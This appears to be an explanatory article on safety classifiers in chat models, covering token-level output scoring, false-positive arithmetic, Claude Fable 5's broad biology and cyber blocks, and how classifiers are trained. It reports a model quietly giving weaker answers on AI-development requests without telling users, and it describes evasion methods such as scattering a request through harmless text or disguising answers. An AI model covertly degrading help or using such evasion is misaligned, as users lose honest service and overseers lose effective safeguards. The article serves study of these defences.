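# Safety classifiers in chat models: how developers refine them and how people try to get past them

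## What is a topic-based safety classifier?

A safety classifier is an AI system that reads what people send to a chat model, or what the model writes back, and decides whether the text falls under a restricted topic such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is separate from the chat model and usually much smaller. When it finds a match, it blocks or redirects the exchange, regardless of what the chat model would have done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such classifiers on their most capable systems. The classifiers also stop many harmless requests, and some people word dangerous requests to get past them, so developers keep changing what the classifiers block. Much of the public evidence concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with unusually broad classifiers.

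Automatic filtering is much older than chat models. E-mail providers used statistical classifiers to sort spam by the early 2000s. Online forums relied on lists of banned words before they adopted trained models that score posts for abuse or sexual content. Some of the older tools are still in use. OpenAI (2025) listed blocklists among its guardrails, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

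### The path of a message

When a user sends a question to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's app, an input classifier checks it first. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifier also checks everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. A paragraph in an attached document can therefore cause a block even if the user never looked at it.

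If the input passes, the chat model begins its answer. Developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, and it can also learn to give partial help instead of only complying or refusing. OpenAI, describing GPT-5, calls binary refusal "especially ill-suited" to dual-use topics, where the same knowledge has legitimate and harmful uses. A general answer on such a topic may be safe where a detailed one would help an attacker. OpenAI therefore trains its models to give "safe-completions", answers that help as much as the safety policy allows.

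An output classifier scores an answer while it appears on the screen. The basic design comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic's safeguards team. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. This score is written p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), where t₁ to tₖ are the first k tokens and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. Once the score passes a fixed level, called the threshold, the system stops the answer.

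The classifier has to stop a flagged answer immediately, because nobody can take back text that a user has already read. In one of Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success turned out to depend on that error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes later designs, which add classifiers that judge the answer together with the request, very small classifiers that read the chat model's internal activity, and checks in two stages.

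What happens after a message is flagged depends on the topic and the product. In Anthropic's apps, the usual result is a fallback, in which a less capable Claude model answers under a notice that the model has switched. For the Fable models, Claude Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The substitute stays in place until the user switches back, which can trigger the same block again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, get no fallback.

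When the output classifier fires partway through, the user gets an interrupted answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that software companies using Claude through its API, the interface for other programs, can have the substitute continue from the partial text. Otherwise, they receive only the partial text, which Anthropic advises them to discard.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. AI researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Anthropic's help page now lists that topic among the visible fallbacks.

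### Refusals and blocks

When a chat model refuses a request, it writes a response saying that it will not help. It may explain why, and the user can reply with more context. A classifier's block comes from outside the chat model, which might have answered the question. If the classifier blocks the user's input, it does so before the chat model can respond.

Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes a model's own refusals from a classifier's blocks but is inconsistent about how each is reported. A table in *Handle streaming refusals* shows the model's refusals arriving as ordinary text and a classifier's block arriving as the technical code "refusal". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide on Anthropic's developer site, also call the two events distinct but say that both produce this code. Programmers can better identify a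 block by the category that usually accompanies it, such as "cyber" or "bio".

Others also confuse a classifier's block with a model's refusal, which is unsurprising given Anthropic's own labels. The News International, in *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), and the Chinese site IT之家, in *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), both use headlines that describe the model as refusing, although the IT之家 article goes on to describe questions being passed to another model. Users have one chat window and one named assistant, and see a question go unanswered. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users experience blocks of reasonable requests "as a model refusing".

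The confusion can distort measurements of a model's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the classifiers blocked, but 55.56 percent when every block counted as a failure, which moved it from second place to 94th. The classifiers caused this gap of almost 38 points by blocking a large share of the questions, so the gap is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

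### Two kinds of error and a threshold

Every decision a classifier makes has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the request really belongs to the restricted topic.

| | Request falls under the restricted topic | Request falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks it | True positive: a correct block | False positive: a harmless request blocked |
| Classifier lets it through | False negative: a restricted request missed | True negative: a harmless request answered |

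Two rates summarise the table. The detection rate is the share of restricted requests that the classifier blocks, or true positives / (true positives + false negatives). The false-positive rate is the share of requests outside the topic that it blocks, or false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

Lowering the threshold tends to raise both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a developer lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the classifier begins to block everything that scores between those values, including both harmful and harmless requests. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Developers sometimes choose a low threshold as a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. To catch more harmful requests without blocking more harmless ones, a developer needs a classifier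 that is better at telling them apart. When a classifier scores a reply token by token, the highest score at any point determines whether the reply is blocked, so one suspicious passage can end a long reply that is otherwise harmless.

Sharma and colleagues report that their improved system raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This figure is the increase in the share of all conversations that ended in a refusal, whether or not the refusal was right, so it differs slightly from a false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 conversations, and is not statistically significant. At the same rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 additional refusals, so an increase that looks negligible in a paper can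 still lead to a steady stream of complaints.

### Topic as a stand-in for harm

The table assumes that someone has decided what counts as restricted. What developers want to prevent is harm, and harm depends on who is asking, what they intend and what they are able to do with the answer. Very little of that is visible in a message. The subject matter is visible, so the classifier works with the subject. (Checking who is asking is the business of separate access programmes.)

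In June 2026 the technology site The Verge put school-level questions to Fable 5, and IT之家 relayed the results. The classifiers blocked questions about hay fever, cell membranes, mitochondria and how asthma drugs work, but sometimes let through "What is DNA?" Opus 4.8, a weaker model, then answered most of the blocked questions in full. Blocking the questions it answered protected nobody, since users still got the same facts. Blocking could help only with harder questions in the same subject, where Fable 5 could offer something Opus 4.8 could not.

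Whether the hay fever block was an error depends on how "false positive" is defined. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines it as a classifier flagging content outside its scope. Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the hay fever question was within scope and blocking it was not a false positive under that definition. Yet Anthropic also calls such blocks false positives in the everyday sense that the request was not dangerous. The two definitions can give very different error rates for the same classifier, so readers of a published rate need to know which one the developer used. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier to allow everyday health and educational questions.

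Programming raises the same difficulty. A programmer might ask why an application crashes when somebody enters a very long name. A good answer may point to a mistake in how the program handles memory, which can also be a security hole. A programmer who wants to fix the hole and an attacker who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier at the end of June 2026, it acknowledged that the new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

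Developers can reduce the problem by defining a topic through tasks instead of subject matter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users may scan source code for vulnerabilities, but that writing exploits or scanning programs in binary form may trigger a fallback. This is presumably because people who have the source code are more often responsible for fixing it. Developers who make this distinction are still guessing about the user from the type of task.

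A classifier may also react to features unrelated to its topic. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of a program, can set off a filter for weapons of mass destruction. The hashes look like encoded text, which people sometimes use to hide a request.

### Which topics, and why a separate system

Anthropic's classifiers first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and later cyberattacks. Another group covers distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic justified this restriction in its launch announcement for Fable 5 by pointing to large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities, which could lead to similarly powerful models without safeguards. A related category covers help with building advanced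 language models. The developer documentation gives a commercial reason for this category, which is that Anthropic's terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing models. Classifiers are therefore used both to prevent mass casualties and to protect Anthropic from business rivals, and an argument for broad blocking in the first case does not automatically apply to the second.

Developers already train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests. They add a separate classifier mainly because people can often get around that training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to give what its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share that succeeded fell from 86 percent with the model's training alone to 4.4 percent with classifiers added. Anthropic designed and ran this test itself, with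 machine-written attacks, so the result is better evidence for the difference between the two set-ups than for how well either would hold up against a determined person.

Training has improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ from Anthropic's, so the figures are not comparable, but they suggest that the weakness of trained refusals in early 2025 was not inherent to language models. OpenAI still kept its classifiers in addition to this training, and it also analyzes conversations afterward for signs of misuse.

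Keeping the classifier separate from the chat model also has practical advantages. A developer can retrain a small classifier on a newly discovered attack without changing the chat model, and can sell the same model under different rules. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved organisations.

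### Classifiers as a condition of release

In May 2025 Anthropic made classifiers part of its conditions for releasing a model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, required stronger precautions for more capable models. If a model could give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic technical education, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold, the company had to apply a stricter standard called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

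Anthropic released every model before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, which relied on training the model to refuse. For Opus 4, it activated ASL-3, which added classifiers that checked inputs and outputs in real time. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but said it was activating them as a precaution, partly to gain experience with them before they became necessary. It said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

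Anthropic aimed the classifiers at long, connected sequences of help towards a weapon. It said they were not meant to withhold single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, but warned that they might still occasionally catch legitimate questions. Thirteen months later, when it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that covering a narrow selection of weapons-related queries was enough, and it set the new model to fall back on most biology and chemistry requests.

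## Why are harmless requests blocked?

Classifiers block harmless requests for three main reasons. Many harmless requests closely resemble dangerous ones. Dangerous requests are also so rare that even a classifier with a very low error rate can be wrong most of the time when it blocks a request. And developers sometimes choose to block requests they believe are harmless. All three reasons applied to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but the third explains most of its users' complaints.

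### Dual use

Medical researchers often have to make or handle dangerous things. Anthropic gives two examples in its August 2026 post on Fable 5's biology safeguards. To produce a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either task could look much like one from someone who wanted to use the pathogen or toxin as a weapon.

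The problem grows as models gain new abilities. Before the launch, Anthropic tested the model underlying Fable 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The model predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. People developing gene therapies want this ability, and someone designing a dangerous virus might too. Shell assembly is, according to Anthropic, the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that the model could design such a virus.

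Computer security has the same difficulty, as Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* points out, and defenders sometimes write a working exploit to prove a vulnerability is real.

A classifier can look for clues in a request, such as the method or the stated purpose. But anyone can state a false purpose, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same sentence in the same context, the classifier has to treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it is trained.

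### The arithmetic of rarity

Most blocks could be wrong even if dual use were no problem, with every request on the restricted topic dangerous and every request outside it harmless, because so few people ask for anything dangerous.

If 100 of 10 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer, are harmful, a classifier that detects 95 percent of harmful exchanges stops 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the harmless exchanges, it stops about 5,000 of those, and only roughly 2 percent of its blocks are correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.38 percent, it stops about 38,000 harmless exchanges, and only about one block in 400 is correct.

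These numbers are illustrative. The second rate borrows the 0.38-point increase in refusals that Anthropic's researchers measured for their 2025 system, but the 100 harmful exchanges are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | False-positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
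| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | about 38,000 | about 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 9,500 | about 5,000 | about 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.38% | 9,500 | about 38,000 | about 20% |

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If d is the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and π the share of all exchanges that are harmful, then the share of blocks that are correct is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the share of blocks that are correct depends almost entirely on f. In the first row of the table, even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95, only about 2 percent of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct while it still caught 95, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

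Someone whose request a classifier blocks is therefore very likely to be innocent, even if the classifier is good. The classifier in the first row, for example, lets 1,999 of every 2,000 harmless exchanges through. Doctors see the same effect when they screen apparently healthy people for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false alarms.

### Exchanges and sessions

People experience a chat model in sessions, which may contain many exchanges, and one block is enough to interrupt a session. If each exchange has a 0.05 percent chance of a wrongful block, a session of 50 exchanges has a chance of

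1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5 percent

of at least one. At 0.38 percent per exchange, the chance is about 17 percent. A programming agent, which is a model that works through a long task by itself, may go through hundreds of exchanges. At the lower rate, a run of 500 has about a 22 percent chance of an interruption.

This calculation assumes that blocks fall at random, but they cluster because people tend to stay on one subject. Someone studying viruses may be blocked in every session, while someone writing poetry may never be. For the same number of blocks, clustering affects fewer sessions but interrupts each of them repeatedly. The average block rate across all users, whether per exchange or per session, can therefore look small while a whole profession finds the model unusable.

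### The safety margin

Developers also block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic, explaining its cybersecurity classifiers at the end of June 2026, sorts requests into four bands: clearly harmless, probably harmless, ambiguous and clearly harmful. Finding vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it may well serve a defensive purpose, while building a chain of exploits is clearly harmful. The probably harmless band is a safety margin, and the classifier blocks it along with the ambiguous and harmful bands, so only requests that look very clearly safe get an answer.

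A simple calculation shows why a developer might want this. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the cost of answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (c + L).

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, including one it is 99.9 percent sure is harmless. This ratio is also invented, but Anthropic reasons similarly about biology, where it says misuse could be catastrophic.

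The fallback to another model strengthens the case for a wide margin, because a user whose request is wrongly blocked loses less by getting an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 than by getting nothing. But L should include only the harm that the blocked answer would add beyond what a person could get elsewhere, and the question about hay fever would have added none. Much of the disagreement about Fable 5 is about how large this added harm is, which is hard to measure and differs from one request to the next.

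Anthropic gives another reason for the margin. Many jailbreaks move a classifier's boundary only slightly, so if the boundary is set to block some harmless requests too, someone who gets a little way past it reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. A developer that expects more determined attackers therefore has reason to widen the margin, though this blocks more requests from people who were not trying to evade anything.

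### The launch of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifiers to cover the exploitation of vulnerabilities and broader offensive work, including scouting a target and moving between computers inside a network. The company later said the safety margin was much larger than in any of its earlier launches.

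Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* and acknowledged that legitimate scientific and security work might go to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

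Anthropic blocked harmless biology requests partly out of caution and partly to save time. A classifier that blocks nearly all of biology is easier to build than one that separates harmless biology from dangerous biology. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model early for people in other fields and planned to narrow the classifier afterwards. Programmers who never ask about biology got the model sooner with almost no drawback. Biologists got little new from the launch, though they could keep using Opus 4.8.

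Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback at all. It published the figure on launch day, so the data must have come from testing or early customers rather than ordinary public use. The figure also predates the stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic introduced when it brought the model back after a suspension in June. The remaining sessions, fewer than 5 percent, include any correct blocks, so their share is not an error rate. If blocks occurred at random, a 5 percent rate per session would correspond to about 0.5 percent per exchange in sessions of ten exchanges and 0.1 percent in sessions of 50.

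Outside testers got very different rates, depending on what they asked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, recorded them on about 35 percent. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. These results are consistent with Anthropic's 95 percent, because ordinary users ask about many things that the classifiers do not cover, though the Vals AI figure would have been more informative for a biologist.

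### Complaints from biologists and security professionals

Some of the blocked requests had little to do with biology. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter described asking Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online, which is a question about media, and what the different types of cancer are. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice that the safeguards cover "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and may also flag safe content. A writer at Understanding AI triggered a switch by asking "What is protein?"

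Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported on launch day that the classifier had fired in six sessions in a row when he typed only "hello", according to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which sends the model a long preamble of instructions and tool descriptions along with the user's message. Famulare concluded that the classifier was scoring the preamble.

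Security professionals were complaining about blocked requests before Fable 5 existed. In April 2026 the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code was blocking vulnerability researchers. One user found that its agents failed when they came across security-related material in the code they were working on, and a developer said that Claude Code returned an error when he asked it to analyse its own source code. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, lists trivial edits among the blocked requests, including changing a setting from true to false and writing "Hello, world!"

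At the end of June, Anthropic tightened the cybersecurity classifier, which now flags routine coding and debugging more often. Luta Security, a security firm, objected that these tasks are "the daily work of defense" and that the change made defenders slower than attackers. This complaint is stronger in one respect than the biologists' complaints about the launch, because programmers lost help that Fable 5 had given them a few weeks earlier, while the biologists had never had a less restricted version of the model.

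Tim Becker, one of the people PiunikaWeb quoted in April, argued more broadly that the blocks mostly hit defenders, because serious attackers run models on their own computers and would not waste a valuable, undisclosed vulnerability by describing it to Anthropic. Attackers are rare enough that nearly everyone a classifier blocks is likely to be innocent, which supports his conclusion. He is also right that a block protects very little when the task is routine and a freely available model does it equally well. But he was speaking two months before Fable 5 launched, about weaker models. Anthropic built the wide margin for Fable 5 because it thought the underlying model could do things that other models could not, and an attacker who wants those abilities has a reason to come to Anthropic.

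David Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety group Palisade Research, told Business Insider that people who keep getting answers from the weaker model may underestimate how capable the best models have become, and that this could mislead policymakers as well as the public. He still regarded the safeguards as a good-faith attempt to reduce risk.

Complaints show what kinds of request a classifier blocks, but they are a poor guide to how often it blocks them, because people post screenshots of a blocked question about protein but not of the many that went through.

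### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, did count both. Its testers took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for language models, using the first 15 in each of eight subjects. They asked each question in a separate run of Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, then put the same questions to Opus 4.8 in the same way.

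| Subject | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 | 4 |
| College chemistry | 9 | 6 |
| College medicine | 8 | 7 |
| Computer security | 0 | 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics (15 each) | 0 | 45 |
| **Total** | **43** | **77** |

Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36 percent, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them. One blocked question was about natural selection in a population of giraffes. Another was about how long the body takes to replenish phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after hard exercise. Each block produced an error message about a possible violation of Anthropic's usage policy, and no substitute model answered. The testers warn that one such error can halt a larger job shared by several agents.

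The testers emphasise that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the more dangerous subject, but the samples are too small to show much about this difference. If the classifier blocked both subjects at the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology requests, but its underlying rate for the subject could still be around 80 percent. The difference between the life sciences and subjects such as philosophy, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

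The test has other limits. The testers did not choose the questions at random, and people seldom ask a chat model to answer with a single letter. Zero blocks in 45 questions on unrelated subjects cannot rule out a false-positive rate of several percent, let alone one of 0.05 percent. The testers call the results a snapshot because Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, as it has since done for biology.

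### Were these blocks errors?

All 120 questions were harmless in the sense that nobody could do damage with the answers. By that standard, the classifiers made 43 mistakes, a false-positive rate of 36 percent.

The false-positive rate is very different when measured against the scope that Anthropic intended. Suppose that this scope included all the questions on biology, virology, chemistry and medicine, but not textbook questions about computer security. Then 60 of the 120 questions were outside the scope, and the classifiers blocked none of them, so the false-positive rate was zero. Their only errors were letting through 17 of the 60 questions within the scope, including four on virology. By this measure the classifiers were slightly too lenient, even though the same results can also be counted in a way that makes them block far too much.

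The first description matters more to users, and the second to an engineer who has to decide what to repair. Anthropic had to change the classifier's rules to let the student's giraffe question through. Retraining the classifier to follow its existing rules more closely would not have helped the student and would have blocked more chemistry questions.

Some critics object to the rules themselves, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would not satisfy them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's decision to show users when it blocks requests about building advanced language models, but thought it would be much better to drop that category of refusals altogether.

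Some blocked requests are outside the classifiers' scope. Blocking "Hello" as biology, or a request to change a setting from true to false as a cyberattack, is an error under either definition, unless something else in the conversation caused the block.

### Does the classifier react to keywords?

When a chat model blocks a harmless request that mentions "protein", users may naturally suspect that the filter is matching words against a list. The testers make a milder version of this criticism, writing that the classifier does not seem to distinguish between mentioning biological concepts and doing research biology.

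Their own results make a simple word list an unlikely explanation. The quoted part of the giraffe question contains no alarming term. It describes an environmental change that favours the tallest animals, and a list broad enough to block that wording would probably have blocked at least one of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics too. None of the 15 questions on computer security was blocked, although exam questions on that subject can hardly avoid its vocabulary. A better explanation is that the biology classifier had learned to recognise the subject of a question and gave little weight to how dangerous the question was, which is roughly what Anthropic had asked for.

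The security result should be read with caution because Vals AI found nearly the opposite when it put cybersecurity questions to Fable 5. Differences between the two sets of questions may explain this. The MMLU questions test concepts, while Anthropic aimed its classifier at exploitation and other offensive tasks. The testers suggest this explanation and also say the security classifier may have been better calibrated than the biology one.

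Inconsistent blocks are also easier to explain with a trained classifier than with a fixed list. Fable 5 answered "What is protein?" normally soon after a first attempt failed, and testers at The Verge found that "What is DNA?" sometimes got through. A fixed list would treat the same words the same way every time, but a small difference in the surrounding text can move a trained classifier's score across the threshold if it is already close. The protein case is weaker evidence because Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier between the two attempts.

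Surrounding text is also the most likely explanation for the blocked "hello", since Famulare's message was a tiny part of what the classifier read. Claude Code's standard preamble does not always cause a block by itself, because the testers also used Claude Code and 77 of their questions went through. Something specific to Famulare's set-up, such as the description of a connected tool, may have added to the score. The trivial edits that failed in Cursor may have failed for a similar reason, because a code editor usually sends part of the surrounding program with the request. In such cases the user sees a block on a harmless sentence and cannot tell which other text triggered it.

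## How are classifiers built to make fewer mistakes?

Most complaints about Fable 5 concerned its rules, which put nearly all of biology off limits. Classifiers also make mistakes in applying their rules, and engineers have become much better at preventing these mistakes. In January 2026, five months before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's researchers described a system that watched for help with CBRN weapons and refused only about one request in 2,000. It builds on Constitutional Classifiers, a method they had published a year earlier.

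### From written rules to examples

The method begins with a classifier constitution, a set of written rules on allowed and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues published the one they used for chemical weapons. The restricted part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The allowed part is much longer and runs from school chemistry and cooking to fireworks and waste water. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and counterfeiting money. This classifier should therefore let through a request for help with counterfeiting, leaving the chat model to refuse it.

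A "helpful-only" language model, which has not been trained to decline harmful requests, then turns the rules into training examples. It writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

Next, the researchers create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions that come before them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They do this to both harmless and harmful examples, so that an unusual language or style is not enough by itself to mark a request as dangerous. The one exception is that they train the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication even if the coded message is innocent. This small safety margin may help explain why strings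 that merely look encoded can set off Anthropic's filters.

Finally, the researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests, which they collected from contractors instead of taking them from users' conversations.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from the allowed half of the constitution, and including them improved detection of attacks by more than 40 percent. These harmless examples help catch harmful requests because a classifier that recognises harmless requests better can use a lower threshold without blocking more of them.

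The researchers also found that they could reduce false positives by identifying harmless topics that one version blocked too often, adding them to the rules and retraining the classifier. This work can continue after release. Anthropic says that in its own testing, the August 2026 update to Fable 5 reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

More training data did not always help. The first prototype's training set included attacks invented by a language model, but the researchers left these out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were so close to the restricted categories that they blurred the line between harmless and restricted content.

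### Training and scoring

The classifiers in the 2025 system are language models retrained for this one task. The researchers got the best results by starting from a model trained only to predict text. Models already trained as assistants retained ideas of harm from that training. Such a model may classify any talk of explosives as dangerous, for example, when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

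The input classifier receives the whole input with a description of the task and predicts the verdict as the next piece of text. To train the output classifier, which scores an answer token by token, the researchers minimise

L = λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)).

Here y is the correct label for the complete answer, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the score after k tokens moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, which keeps the classifier from losing its language ability, and λ is the weight given to that penalty.

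One high score is enough to stop an answer, so during training the researchers gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far. They found that this improves performance. They do not use the highest score from the start because the classifier would then learn from only one token in each answer, which can make training unstable.

An output classifier could flag a harmful answer only after the user has read the dangerous part. Sharma and colleagues tested for this with about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. They cut each answer off where the classifier would have stopped it, then used a language model to check the part the user would have seen. The model detected harmful content in 1.17 percent of the attempts.

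Developers partly choose how many harmless requests a finished system blocks. The researchers first set limits on false positives for public collections of requests. For longer conversations from WildChat, a set of real exchanges with ChatGPT, the limit was an increase of 0.5 percentage points. They then chose the input and output thresholds that together caught the most attacks within those limits.

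### From 44 percent to 0.38

The first prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. The researchers had deliberately made it strict for a public contest to break it, and they called its refusal rate impractical. An improved version covering the same subjects lowered the false-positive rate to about 1.74 percent. The researchers credit the lower rate to a longer list of allowed topics, new thresholds and more varied training examples.

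A different system, which covered only chemical weapons, produced the 0.38-point rise in refusals. Its narrower subject may explain part of the difference between 1.74 and 0.38, and the smaller figure counts only refusals beyond those the chat model already made. This system needed 23.7 percent more computation than the chat model alone, even though its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they protected.

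The classifiers blocked chemistry questions more often than average. On 1,000 chemistry requests from WildChat, they blocked 3.4 percent in addition to the 3.6 percent that the chat model refused. They blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26 percent of the harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions while catching the same share of attacks. This suggests that the smaller ones failed partly because they lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish hard questions from dangerous ones, so more examples of the same kind might not have fixed the problem.

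### Judging the answer with the request

The 2025 design has a structural weakness because one classifier checks only the request and the other checks only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by scattering a request through a longer harmless text or by getting the model to disguise its answer. The request and the answer could then each look innocent when checked separately.

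The team's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then rereads it with the growing answer. It needed no special training, since the existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. The refusal rate on real traffic was also lower, at 0.038 percent compared with 0.073 percent for the team's version of the older design. Context may help both by exposing a disguised answer and by clearing one that looks suspicious only when read alone.

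The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run, because a larger model now read the answers. Paid red-teamers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often against it, with two in 226,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four if both systems were equally strong.

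### Cascades

Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers use with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a block.

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges. The first stage flags 5 percent of them, or 50,000, and the second stage blocks 1 percent of those, or 500. Users see a block rate of 0.05 percent, although the first stage raised an alarm a hundred times as often. If checking an exchange costs one unit in the first stage and 20 in the second, the bill is

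1,000,000 × 1 + 50,000 × 20 = 2 million units.

Running the second stage on everything would cost 20 million, so the cascade costs a tenth as much. In general, if the second stage costs r times as much as the first and receives a share e of the traffic, the cascade's cost relative to running the second stage on everything is

1/r + e.

In the example, this is 1/20 + 0.05 = 0.1. Once e is small, sending even fewer exchanges onward saves little compute, and the amount the first stage uses matters more.

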